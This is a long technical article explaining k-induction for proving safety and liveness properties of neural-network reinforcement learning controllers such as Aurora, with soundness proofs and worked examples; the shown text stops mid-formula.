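# Proving that learned controllers behave correctly at every time step: k-induction for deep reinforcement learning

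## Background: repeated decisions, bounded checks and properties without a time limit

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The network receives a description of the current state and outputs an action, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to a numerical reward. The trained network is a policy, which is a fixed function from the observed state to an action. Researchers have trained policies to set the sending rate of Internet traffic, pick the resolution of streamed video and schedule jobs on computing clusters. These policies run in a loop. Each action changes the surroundings, which produce the network's next input, and the loop can continue for as long as the device stays on.

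Formally verifying a policy means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. Existing tools can often do this for one call of a small network. Repeated calls make verification harder, because a guarantee about the first ten calls does not cover the eleventh. k-induction is a proof method that addresses this problem by trying to show that k consecutive acceptable states, starting anywhere, can never lead to an unacceptable one.

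### The policy and its environment as a transition system

A transition system consists of a set S of states, a set I ⊆ S of initial states, and a transition relation T, where T(x, x′) holds if the system can move from x to x′ in one step. A run is a sequence of states in which T holds between each state and the next. Unless stated otherwise, a run can start anywhere in S, not only in I.

The standard example is Aurora, a learned congestion controller. Congestion control sets how fast a sender transmits data over a network whose spare capacity it cannot observge directly. Sending too fast makes packets queue up or get lost, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's neural network outputs a single number a. According to *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the system, a positive a raises the current sending rate by multiplying it by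 1 + αa, a negative a lowers it by dividing it by 1 − αa, and zero leaves it unchanged, where α is a scaling constant.

The input is a sliding window of recent measurements. For each past decision it holds three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether packet delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay divided by the smallest delay so far (never below 1);
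- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive (also never below 1).

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines a state as one possible input to the network, made up of 30 numbers that cover the last ten decisions. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) also includes the network's output in the state, because whether a state is bad usually depends on what the policy does there.

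A transition shifts the window by dropping the oldest triple of measurements, moving the other nine along one place and adding a new triple. T(x, x′) is false whenever the nine triples that x and x′ should share do not match, which rules out many candidate successors. The new triple comes from the environment, which can respond to the same action in many ways, so T is a relation and not a function, even though the network is deterministic.

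The choice of initial states depends on the application. A congestion controller should recover from any situation, such as a route change or the arrival of a competing sender, so both studies let I be all of S for Aurora. For Pensieve, a learned video streamer, Eliyahu and colleagues use a much smaller set, in which the client has downloaded exactly one chunk of video, at the default bitrate, and the rest of the history is zero.

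### Networks and verification queries

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers and adds a constant. In a ReLU network, hidden neurons then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative results with zero. The output layer usually skips this step. Such a network is piecewise linear. Once we know which hidden neurons output zero, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant, but n hidden neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs.

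The Aurora network in these studies has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. The original used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function that many verifiers could not handle at the time. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network, which earned a similar reward. Their results therefore apply to a modified version of the published controller.

A verification query consists of a network N, a precondition P on the input, and a postcondition Q on the output. The solver decides whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q is the *negation* of the desired property. If the answer is SAT, the solver returns an input that violates the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that P allows.

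Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two small hidden layers and one output. Suppose the output should always be positive. Then P is "true", because any input is allowed, and Q is "the output is at most 0". On the input (1, 1), the first hidden layer computes ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0. The second hidden layer turns these into 0 and 9, and the output is −18, so the answer is SAT, with (1, 1) as the counterexample.

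The main k-induction studies of learned controllers use Marabou, an open-source solver. Isac (2026) explains in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* that the solver uses linear programming to look for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If those values violate a ReLU constraint, Marabou splits the query into cases, and the whole query is UNSAT only if every case is UNSAT.

Version 2.0 of Marabou dates from 2024. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a search procedure that is sound and complete for piecewise-linear constraints, and an option to produce a checkable proof of an UNSAT answer. Marabou took second place in the field's annual competition in 2023, but it is not among the entrants listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) or *The 7th International Verification of Neural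 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN, a solver that runs on graphics processors, won in both years. Researchers still use Marabou, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a new way of choosing case splits to its latest version. The solving times in the 2021 studies therefore come from an old release of a CPU-based tool and are weak evidence about what today's fastest solvers could do with the same queries.

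### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a claim that the system never reaches a bad state. A predicate B marks the bad states, and a violation is a finite run that starts in an initial state and contains a state where B holds.

One of Aurora's safety properties concerns a link with a shallow buffer, where packets cannot pile up. Delay therefore stays low even when the sender sends too fast and many packets are lost. The controller should slow down in this case. Eliyahu and colleagues call a state bad if all ten latency gradients lie in [−0.01, 0.01], all ten latency ratios lie in [1.00, 1.01], all ten sending ratios are at least 2 (at most half the traffic gets through), and the network's output is still zero or positive. They acknowledge that the constants are somewhat arbitrary.

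A liveness property requires that the system eventually reach a good state, marked by a predicate G. For Aurora, the property is that the controller eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. A state is not good if the gradients and latency ratios lie in the same narrow ranges, every sending ratio equals 1, and the output is zero or negative. The property therefore constrains the controller only while conditions stay excellent, because any state with worse conditions counts as good whatever the controller does.

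A finite run cannot by itself refute a liveness claim, because a good state might still come next. The usual solution is to search for a run that starts in an initial state and returns to a state it has already visited without passing through a good one. The system could repeat this loop forever. With real-valued measurements, a run can also continue forever without repeating a state or reaching a good one. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop search cannot find such violations.

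Loops are also impossible in Pensieve, because its input includes the number of video chunks still to download. That number falls at every step, so no state recurs. For this case, the same researchers use "bounded liveness", where a violation is a run of fixed length whose last stretch contains no good state. Because this property covers only finitely many steps, it is not strictly a liveness property.

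### Unrolling and bounded model checking

An ordinary verification query covers one call of the network. To cover k successive calls, a tool can place k copies of the network side by side in one larger network and add constraints that link each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. This is unrolling. Bounded model checking uses it to search for a violation close to an initial state. For a safety property the query is:

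∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ( B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ) )

The formula is true when the first of the k states is initial, each later state can follow the one before, and at least one state is bad. A run of k states contains k − 1 transitions. The query for a liveness property keeps the first two conditions and replaces the last bracket with the requirement that none of the k states is good and that xₖ equals an earlier state, which closes the loop.

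The toy network from above shows how to write this as a solver query. Both inputs stay within [−1, 1]. After a positive output, the environment raises each input by at most 1/2, and after a zero or negative output, it lowers each by at most 1/2. The property requires the output to stay below 10 at every step. For k = 3, the combined network has six inputs, x₁ to x₆, and three outputs, y₁ to y₃. The precondition puts all six inputs in [−1, 1] and adds the links between copies. For example, if y₁ > 0, then x₃ lies between x₁ and x₁ + 1/2, and x₄ lies between x₂ and x₂ + 1/2. The postcondition is that y₁, y₂ or y₃ is at least 10. Because the precondition mentions outputs as well as inputs, unrolling needs a solver that supports such constraints, as Marabou does.

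Eliyahu and colleagues automated this construction in a tool called whiRL, known as whiRL 1.0 since its successor appeared. The user supplies the trained network, lower and upper bounds for each input, the initial states, the transition relation, the predicate B or G, and a value of k. The tool builds the unrolled query and passes it to Marabou. It handles only deterministic policies, and in practice the user has to write all the conditions as linear or piecewise-linear constraints. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

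Bounded checks become too slow fairly quickly as k grows. Deciding queries about ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows like 2ⁿ for a network with n nodes, or 2ᵏⁿ for k copies of it. Five copies of the Aurora network already contain 240 ReLU neurons. Actual running times are far below the worst case, but they also rise sharply with k. For one Aurora property, whiRL 1.0 needed seconds up to k = 3 and hours at k = 7 and 8, and it hit a 24-hour limit at k = 9.

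Until recently, VNN-LIB, the language in which most solvers accept queries, was also a poor fit. Version 1.0 allowed only a single network with one input and one output, so users first had to merge the copies of the network into one model file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents a solver from reusing what it derives about one copy when it analyses the others. Their new version lets a query declare that several networks are equal.

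### Environments that allow too much

Writing down T exactly is often impossible. For example, nobody has a precise formula for how the Internet will respond when one sender changes its rate. An over-approximation can be used instead, which is a relation that allows every real transition and possibly some unreal ones. The Aurora relation is an over-approximation because it enforces the sliding window and ties the newest entry to the policy's last action, but does not model the link's capacity or the competing traffic.

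Every real run is also a run of the over-approximated system, so if the solver finds no violation in the over-approximated system, the real system has none either. If the solver does find a violation, it may be a false alarm that relies on a transition that could never occur, such as a jump in delay that no physical queue could produce. Someone therefore has to check each counterexample against the actual system.

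Amir and colleagues also use over-approximation to simplify queries. The user marks some input fields as irrelevant, and the tool lets them take any value. If the simplified query is UNSAT, the original is too. If the simplified query gives a spurious SAT answer, the tool returns to the original query.

All of this depends on T including every possible transition. If the modeller leaves one out, an UNSAT answer can be wrong about the deployed system, and the solver's output won't show the error. An answer can also be wrong because many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, whereas the deployed network runs in finite-precision floating point. Roy and colleagues note that a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the program that runs. Their format allows real-valued reasoning only if the person writing the query explicitly permits it.

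### What an UNSAT answer at depth k leaves open

If the model is faithful and the safety query above is UNSAT, no run of k states from an initial state contains a bad state. If every state also has a successor, the system cannot reach a bad state in k − 1 steps or fewer. The result implies nothing about step k, even after a long series of UNSAT results. For example, if a system's only state variable is a counter that starts at 0 and increases by one at each step, and the state is bad when the counter is 100, the query is UNSAT for every k from 1 to 100 and SAT at k = 101.

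A bounded check is a full proof in some cases. If every run ends after a known number of steps, as with a short video, a check of that length covers every run completely. If the system has finitely many states, a check is also complete once k is large enough to cover every reachable state, although that k can be enormous. If every state is initial, as for Aurora, checking k = 1 is enough to prove safety. Any bad state would itself be the start of a violating run, so UNSAT at k = 1 means that S contains no bad state.

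This last shortcut does not work for liveness. When whiRL 1.0 found no loop of non-good states up to some k, there could still be a longer loop or an endless run of such states without a loop. Amir and colleagues, two of whom had worked on whiRL 1.0, judged that it could find violations but could not prove properties of practical interest without very strong assumptions, such as that runs stop after very few steps. Their successor tool, whiRL 2.0, adds a second kind of query, in which the sequence of k states may start at any state in S.

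## The proof rule: base case, inductive step and what they establish

If a search for violations of a safety property allows runs to start anywhere, a run can start in a bad state or one step away from it. The solver would then nearly always find a violation, even if no real execution could produce it. k-induction therefore restricts the search to runs whose first k states are all acceptable. If no such run can continue into a bad state, and every real execution begins with k acceptable states, then no execution ever reaches a bad state.

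### The two safety queries

Let P(x) mean that x is not bad, so P is the negation of B. The base case is the bounded check from the previous section, written with P:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ( ¬P(x₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(xₖ) )

The inductive step drops the initial states and adds one more state at the end:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ₊₁)

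If the inductive-step query is SAT, the solver returns k consecutive acceptable states followed by a bad one. If it is UNSAT, any k consecutive acceptable states, reachable or not, always lead to another acceptable state. If the base-case query is also UNSAT, P is k-inductive. For k = 1 this is ordinary induction, where every initial state is acceptable and no transition leads from an acceptable state to a bad one.

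Evaluating P usually requires the policy's output, so the inductive step needs k + 1 linked copies of the network. For the 48-neuron Aurora network, k = 2 means 144 ReLU neurons. Reinfier, a verifier for learned controllers described in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), uses the same two queries and also unrolls the network k + 1 times for the inductive step.

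Papers number k differently, which matters when comparing results. Here, k is the number of consecutive states that the inductive step assumes to be acceptable. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, uses the same convention. Other papers call ordinary induction "depth 0" or "0-induction", so their numbers are one lower than those here.

### Why the rule is sound

To prove the rule sound, suppose both queries are UNSAT, yet some run x₁, x₂, … from an initial state reaches a bad state. Let xₘ be the first bad state. If m ≤ k, then xₘ is among the first k states, which contradicts the base case. If m > k, then the k states before xₘ are all acceptable, because xₘ is the first bad one. Those k states followed by xₘ satisfy every condition of the inductive step, which contradicts its UNSAT result. So no such run exists. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding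 Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) gives a formal version of this argument for a variant of the rule, with the same split into early and late positions.

The proof requires the base case to cover all of the first k states. For example, a system might have an acceptable initial state a and a bad state b, with transitions only from a to b and from b to itself. The inductive step at k = 2 is UNSAT because no transition leads to a, so two acceptable states never occur in a row. A base case that covered only the initial state would also pass. But the system reaches b after one step, which the full base case at k = 2 detects.

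The case m ≤ k also assumes that a run reaching a bad state at position m can be extended to k states. Otherwise the base case, which covers only runs of exactly k states, would miss the bad state. The assumption holds if every state has a successor, and it is unnecessary if the tool runs the base case for each length from 1 to k.

### Alternating the two queries

Nobody knows in advance which k will work, or whether the property is true at all. The usual procedure therefore interleaves refutation and proof:

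1. Set k to 1.
2. Solve the base case. If it is SAT, the solver has found a run from an initial state to a bad state, so report the violation and stop.
3. Solve the inductive step. If it is UNSAT, the property holds for all time, so stop.
4. Otherwise raise k by one and return to step 2, unless the time limit has passed.

A SAT answer in step 3 does not by itself prove or refute the property, because the k acceptable states may be unreachable. The whiRL 2.0 tool of Amir and colleagues follows this scheme.

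Raising k can only help the inductive step. If k + 1 acceptable states could precede a bad one, deleting the first would leave a counterexample for k. Every k-inductive property is therefore also (k + 1)-inductive, as *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) notes, so starting with too large a k wastes computing time but does not rule out any proofs.

The standard reference for the method is *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000) by Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, who wanted to verify digital circuits. They used a SAT solver, which decides whether some assignment of true and false to a circuit's variables satisfies a formula. Earlier reports had described applications of such methods, but the three researchers said nobody had properly documented the methods themselves. They recommended starting above the lowest k because, in their experience, the queries that failed to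 finish a proof took much longer than the one that finally succeeded, and skipping some of them saved time. However, a violation found this way may not be the shortest one.

Their experiments compared optimised circuits from the chip maker Xilinx with behavioural descriptions that other engineers had written separately. A 64-bit counter passed with ordinary induction in about one second. An 11-bit counter with pipeline stages, which delay its output, needed k = 3 for one stage, 7 for two and 11 for three, and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds respectively. They were surprised that most of their examples needed only a small k.

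Unlike a circuit, a policy that reads real-valued measurements has infinitely many possible states. *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (de Moura, Rueß and Sorea, 2003) extended k-induction to infinite-state systems by replacing the plain SAT solver with one that also handles constraints such as linear inequalities over real numbers. The k-induction queries for neural networks contain constraints of this kind.

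### What a larger k buys

A k-inductive property P need not be inductive in the ordinary sense, but it always contains a set that is. A state x is *k-safe*, written Q(x), if every run of at most k states starting at x stays inside P. Three checks show that Q is an inductive invariant and implies P.

The base case shows that every initial state is in Q. Every state in Q satisfies P, because a run of one state is the state itself.

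It remains to show that no transition leaves Q. Suppose x is in Q and the system can move from x to y. Take any run y₁, …, yⱼ with y₁ = y and j ≤ k. If j < k, then x, y₁, …, yⱼ has at most k states, so all of them satisfy P because x is in Q. If j = k, the same reasoning shows that the k consecutive states x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁ satisfy P, so the inductive step gives P(yₖ). Every run of at most k states from y therefore stays in P, so y is in Q.

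*Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) contains an example small enough to do by hand. Three variables x, y and z start as 0, 1 and 2, and at each step the values rotate, so x takes the value of y, y that of z, and z that of x. The property is x ≠ y. Ordinary induction fails because x ≠ y now does not imply y ≠ z, which the property requires one step later. Assuming the property in two successive states gives x ≠ y and y ≠ z, but not z ≠ x, which the third state requires. Assuming it in three gives all three inequalities, and the fourth state requires only x ≠ y again, so k = 3 succeeds. Here Q is the set of states where all three values differ, which is the invariant a person would write down, but k-induction does not require anyone to state it.

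Once k-induction succeeds, runs from Q never leave Q, so a state that is safe for k steps is safe forever. Q is then the largest inductive invariant inside P, meaning that it contains all the others. In principle, ordinary induction can therefore prove anything that k-induction can, given the right strengthening.

The gain comes from how the condition is written. Because Q is defined in terms of every run, checking directly that no transition leaves Q would mean searching for a state x from which *all* short runs are fine and a successor y from which *some* short run is not. An ordinary neural network query can only express that some assignment exists, which is all the inductive step requires. *2LS for Program Analysis* describes k-induction as a trade-off in which a more complex check allows a simpler invariant.

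*Interpolating Strong Induction* (V K, Vizel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what this can save with an 8-bit counter c that climbs from 0 to 64 and then resets. The property to prove is c < 66. Ordinary induction fails because c = 65 satisfies the property but leads to 66, which does not. Induction with k = 2 succeeds because no state leads to 65. Ordinary induction also works if c ≠ 65 is added to the property, but methods that keep k = 1 and search for this strengthening piece by piece may need at least 64 iterations.

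For systems with true/false variables, V K and colleagues note that the strengthened formula can be exponentially larger than the original in the worst case, although the two are usually similar in size in practice. They also report that in some logical languages a k-inductive property has no ordinary strengthening. This is consistent with the proof above, because Q always exists as a set of states, even if the language has no formula for it. Linear constraints over real numbers allow such a formula, so for a ReLU network with piecewise-linear conditions, Q is a finite union of flat-sided regions, though the number of regions may be enormous.

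Another construction uses the states leading up to a given state rather than those that follow it. Let F(X) be the set of all initial states together with all successors of states in X. Start with X₀ = P, and let each Xⱼ₊₁ be the part of F(Xⱼ) that lies in P. If F(Xₖ₋₁) is contained in P, then every reachable state satisfies P. This inclusion combines the base case and the inductive step, because Xₖ₋₁ contains the states at the end of k acceptable states in a row, plus the ends of shorter acceptable runs from an initial state. Each Xⱼ₊₁ is contained in Xⱼ, so F(Xₖ₋₁) ⊆ P also implies F(Xₖ₋₁) ⊆ Xₖ₋₁, which makes Xₖ₋₁ an inductive invariant. *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) generalises the rule to objects that need not be sets of states, and other researchers have used that form to verify probabilistic programs.

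A proof by k-induction can also be turned into a certificate that a simple checker can confirm. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) builds an enlarged circuit that stores k successive states of the original, with flags marking which copies are already in use. If the original property is k-inductive, a corresponding property of the enlarged circuit is inductive in the ordinary sense.

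### The liveness query

For liveness, Amir and colleagues use a single query:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The liveness query is SAT if some run of k states, starting anywhere, contains no good state. It needs k copies of the network, one fewer than the safety step.

The liveness proof needs no base case because its query includes no assumption about earlier states. If the query is UNSAT, every sequence of k consecutive states contains a good one, including the first k states of every execution. In the safety proof, the inductive step shows only that if k consecutive states are acceptable, the next one is too, so a base case must show that the first k states are acceptable.

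That conclusion is stronger than liveness, which requires only that a good state eventually comes, with no limit on the wait. An UNSAT answer gives a limit that holds from every state, including after each good state, so good states recur for as long as the system runs. With k = 5, for example, the system never passes through more than four non-good states in a row. The result assumes that runs continue. If a non-good state has no successor, the system can stop there, and the query at k = 2 will not detect it.

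The liveness proof has no base case or inductive assumption, but its connection to the safety rule explains the name "induction". We can add a counter to the system that records how many non-good states have just occurred in a row, and call a state bad when the counter reaches k. To get from k acceptable states to a bad one, the counter must rise from 0 to k one step at a time, which takes k consecutive non-good states. If the liveness query is UNSAT, this is impossible, so the safety property "the counter stays below k" is k-inductive.

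Unlike in the safety base case, a SAT answer here does not prove a violation. The k non-good states may be unreachable. Even when every state is initial, as in the Aurora model, the answer proves only that the system can fail to reach a good state within k states. The alternating procedure for liveness therefore still uses the loop search from the previous section to find violations and the query above to look for a proof.

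### Completeness on finite systems

Plain k-induction is sound, but it may be unable to prove a true property for any k, even in a system with four states. In an example from de Moura and colleagues, the bad state is q₄, and an unreachable state q₃ has transitions to itself and to q₄. The inductive-step query is SAT for every k, because a run can stay in q₃ for k states and then move to q₄. The set of states that excludes q₃ and q₄ is an inductive invariant, so a property can have an inductive strengthening even when plain k-induction fails for every k.

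Sheeran and colleagues removed this obstacle by requiring all k + 1 states in the inductive step to be distinct. The added condition is:

xᵢ ≠ xⱼ for all 1 ≤ i < j ≤ k + 1

The restricted rule is still sound. If any run from an initial state reaches a bad state, a shortest such run cannot repeat a state, because cutting out the loop between the two occurrences would make it shorter. Only its last state is bad, since otherwise it could end sooner. So either the base case finds this run, or its final k + 1 states are distinct and form a counterexample to the restricted inductive step.

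The restricted rule is also complete on finite systems. If a system has n states, no run contains n + 1 distinct states, so the inductive step must be UNSAT by k = n. Given enough time, the alternating procedure therefore ends with a proof or a violation for every property.

The guarantee is mostly theoretical, because n can be extremely large. The number of inequalities also grows with the square of k, which Sheeran and colleagues identify as the limiting factor. They also considered a stricter condition, that the run must be a shortest path between its end points. This can end the search much earlier, but a plain SAT solver cannot process the condition, because "no shorter path exists" is another statement about all runs.

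Requiring states to be distinct is much less effective without the inductive assumption. The TU Graz course slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026) give the example of a program that counts from 0 to n, resets and starts again. Proving that the counter stays below n + 1 by exploring every run of distinct states takes about n steps. Ordinary induction proves it at k = 1, because any value below n + 1 either increases to at most n or resets to 0.

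### Why distinct states do not help with real-valued states

The completeness proof relies on running out of new states, which never happens in an infinite system. De Moura and colleagues give an example with one integer x that starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step. The property x ≠ 3 holds because x is always even. But for any k, the sequence 3 − 2k, …, −1, 1, 3 consists of k distinct acceptable states followed by a bad one, so no k can prove the property, with or without the extra condition.

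The inductive step can fail for every k even when the states stay within bounds. *Property-Directed k-Induction* (Jovanović and Dutertre, 2016) gives an example with two real variables that start at x = 0 and y = 1/2. Each step adds y to x and then halves y, so x takes the values 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the property x < 1 always holds. But the inductive step can also start from states the system never reaches. From x = −1/2 and y = 1, x goes to 1/2 and then to 1, so the step fails for k = 2. With the same y, it fails for k = 3 from x = −3/4, and for any larger k from some x closer to −1. All these runs stay within −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and no state repeats because y halves each time.

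Models of a policy's environment make the condition weaker still. If the environment may return any measurement within a range, a tiny change in one measurement is usually enough to prevent a run from repeating a state. A real controller computes with 32-bit numbers and therefore has finitely many states, but 30 such inputs allow up to 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations, and a proof that might need that many copies of the network is impractical.

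de Moura and colleagues did find a general condition under which completeness survives. Instead of forbidding equal states, their rule forbids certain pairs in which one state *simulates* the other. Roughly, a state simulates another if it can match every transition out of that state or, in a second version, every transition into it. The match need only work in one direction. The method is complete exactly when there is an upper limit on the length of runs without such pairs. This covers timed automata, which are finite state machines with real-valued clocks, because the infinitely many clock readings fall into finitely many equivalent regions. A neural network in a real-valued environment does not generally come with such a division into finitely many regions.

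### A compactness argument for liveness

Liveness is more favourable. Under three conditions, either the system has an infinite run of non-good states or the liveness query is UNSAT for some k. The conditions are:

- the state space S is compact, which for a set of real vectors means that it is bounded and contains its boundary;
- the transition relation T is closed, so that the limit of a convergent sequence of allowed transitions is also an allowed transition;
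- the set N of non-good states is closed.

To prove this, let Rₖ be the set of states from which some run of k states stays inside N. The runs of k states inside N form a closed subset of a compact space, so the set of these runs is compact, and so is Rₖ, the set of their starting states. The sets are nested, with Rₖ₊₁ inside Rₖ, because every run of k + 1 states begins with a run of k states.

Now suppose that the query is SAT for every k, so that no Rₖ is empty. The sets Rₖ are nested, non-empty and compact, so they have a common point x. For every k, x has at least one successor in Rₖ. The successors of x in Rₖ also form nested, non-empty compact sets as k varies, so x has a successor y that belongs to every Rₖ. Repeating the argument from y builds an infinite run inside N. Therefore, if no such run exists, some Rₖ must be empty, and the query is UNSAT for that k.

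When every state is initial, the procedure will therefore eventually prove every true liveness property, if each query gets enough time. It may not detect every false one, because the infinite run that violates the property may never return to an earlier state. The search for loops then fails at every k, and the proof query stays SAT. When only some states are initial, the procedure may also fail to prove a true property at any k, because the proof query can stay SAT due to an infinite run that starts in a state the system never reaches.

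The argument does not carry over to safety. As k increases, counterexamples to the safety step extend further back from a bad state, as in the system of Jovanović and Dutertre. Compactness could at most give an infinite sequence of states leading up to the bad state, and that sequence need not contain an initial state.

Each condition is needed. To see why the input must be bounded, let x be any non-negative number, let each step subtract 1 until x reaches 0, and call a state non-good when x ≥ 1. Every run reaches a good state, but a run from x = k passes through k non-good states first, so no single k works for all runs. To see why the inequalities can't be strict, let x lie between 0 and 1, let each step double it up to a maximum of 1, and call a state non-good when 0 < x ≤ 1/2. Every run again reaches a good state, but a run from x = 1/2ᵏ passes through k non-good states first. The strict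 inequality leaves out the boundary point x = 0, where the system would stay forever.

The transition relation can also contain strict inequalities. In the toy network from the previous section, the inputs may rise after an output greater than zero and may fall after an output of zero or less. This relation is not closed, because positive outputs that shrink towards zero all permit a rise, but an output of exactly zero does not. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" closes the relation and only adds transitions, so an UNSAT answer for the enlarged relation still proves the original property. However, the added transitions could create an infinite bad run that the original system lacks.

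The compactness argument applies to Aurora's first liveness property, which requires the controller to eventually increase its rate under excellent conditions. The property's non-good states confine all 30 measurements to closed, bounded ranges and require an output of at most zero. Only runs inside N matter, so a bounded N is enough even if S is unbounded. The companion property requires the controller to eventually slow down when losses are heavy. Amir and colleagues define it with every sending ratio at least 2 and state no upper limit. Unless the user adds one, the compactness argument does not guarantee that a suitable k exists, although a particular k may still succeed.

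### Distinct states in a liveness query

Requiring distinct states makes the safety rule complete on finite systems, but adding the same condition to the liveness query makes the proof unsound. Consider a system with a single state, which is not good and has a transition to itself. A good state never occurs. At k = 2 the modified query requires two different states, so it is UNSAT, which would wrongly count as a proof of the liveness property.

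Cutting a loop out of a run that violates a safety property leaves a shorter run that still violates it, whereas in a liveness violation, the loop is what violates the property. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) point out that on a finite system, a liveness violation can always take the form of a path into a loop with no good state along the way. A condition that excludes repeated states therefore excludes every violation of this form.

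If read as a complete test, the liveness formula that Yang and colleagues give for Reinfier misses runs that cycle without ever reaching a good state. The formula lists "no state equals an earlier one" among its premises and concludes that some state is good. A run that repeats a state fails the premises, so it satisfies the formula whether or not it reaches a good state. The surrounding text mentions optional cycle detection, but the formula exempts cycles instead of searching for them.

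A separate search for loops repairs the argument. Suppose that the distinct-states query is UNSAT at k, and that bounded model checking finds no loop of non-good states within the first k states of any run from an initial state. If such a run began with k non-good states, two of them would have to be equal by the first result. The run would then contain a loop of non-good states within its first k states, which the second result rules out. So every run from an initial state reaches a good state within its first k states.

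On a finite system this combination is complete, and it tolerates unreachable loops, which would keep the plain query SAT for every k. However, it proves less than the plain query does, because the deadline of k states applies only from the start of an execution, not from every state.

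## Why the inductive step fails on true properties

On a finite system, k-induction with distinct states proves or refutes every safety property once k is large enough, but this is not guaranteed for real-valued systems. A controller with a single ReLU neuron is enough to show how the inductive step can fail on a true property, and why raising k helps in some cases but never helps in others.

### A controller with one neuron

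A vehicle moves along a line and should come to rest at position 8. Its state consists of a position p and a speed v. At each step the vehicle moves forward by v, and the policy computes the next speed from the current position:

p′ = p + v

v′ = ReLU(2 − p/4)

The policy uses the position before the move, so it always reacts one step late. The state space contains all pairs with p ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 8, and the only initial state is p = 0, v = 0. From there the system has just one run:

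| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position p | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Speed v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.625 |

The vehicle slows down as it approaches 8 and never gets there. To prove this, let d = 8 − p be the remaining distance. As long as d is not negative, the policy's output is d/4, so the distances follow the rule

dₜ₊₂ = dₜ₊₁ − dₜ/4

Every solution of this rule has the form dₜ = (a + bt)/2ᵗ for some constants a and b. The real run starts with two distances of 8, which gives dₜ = 8(t + 1)/2ᵗ, or 8, 8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5 and so on. The distances shrink towards zero but stay positive. This means p < 8 at every step, so the properties p ≤ 9 and p ≤ 8 are both true.

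### The limit p ≤ 9: three failures, then a proof

For the property p ≤ 9, the inductive step is SAT for k = 1, 2 and 3. These are possible counterexamples:

| k | First state | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 9, v = 1 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | p = 0, v = 8 | 0, 8, 10 |
| 3 | p = 0, v = 7 | 0, 7, 9, 9.25 |

In the last row, the vehicle first jumps from 0 to 7. The policy calculates the next speed from the position before the jump, 0, so the speed is 2 and the vehicle moves to 9. It then uses position 7 to set a speed of 2 − 7/4 = 1/4, and the vehicle ends at 9.25. Every transition follows the equations, but the first state cannot occur because the real vehicle never moves faster than 2.

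At k = 4 the step is UNSAT. Suppose four positions p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ are all at most 9 and p₅ is above 9. The vehicle must have moved in the last step, so the speed 2 − p₃/4 was positive and p₃ < 8. Speeds are never negative, so p₁ and p₂ are also below 8, and all three relevant ReLUs output a positive number. This gives

p₃ = p₂ + 2 − p₁/4

p₄ = p₃ + 2 − p₂/4

p₅ = p₄ + 2 − p₃/4

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives p₅ = 5.5 + p₂/2 − 3p₁/16. Because p₃ < 8, the first equation also gives p₂ < 6 + p₁/4. Together they imply

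p₅ < 8.5 − p₁/16 ≤ 8.5

This contradicts p₅ > 9. The base case also holds, since the first four positions are 0, 0, 2 and 4, so k-induction proves p ≤ 9 at every time step. The argument uses the number 9 only at the end, and the same induction with k = 4 also proves any tighter bound down to p ≤ 8.5.

The same calculation works for every k from 3 upwards. Number the k + 1 states from 0 to k and write their distances as (a + bt)/2ᵗ, where a is at most 8 because p cannot be negative. If the vehicle moves in the last step, the distance at position k − 2 is positive, so a + b(k − 2) > 0. It follows that the last position is below

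8 + 16/((k − 2)2ᵏ)

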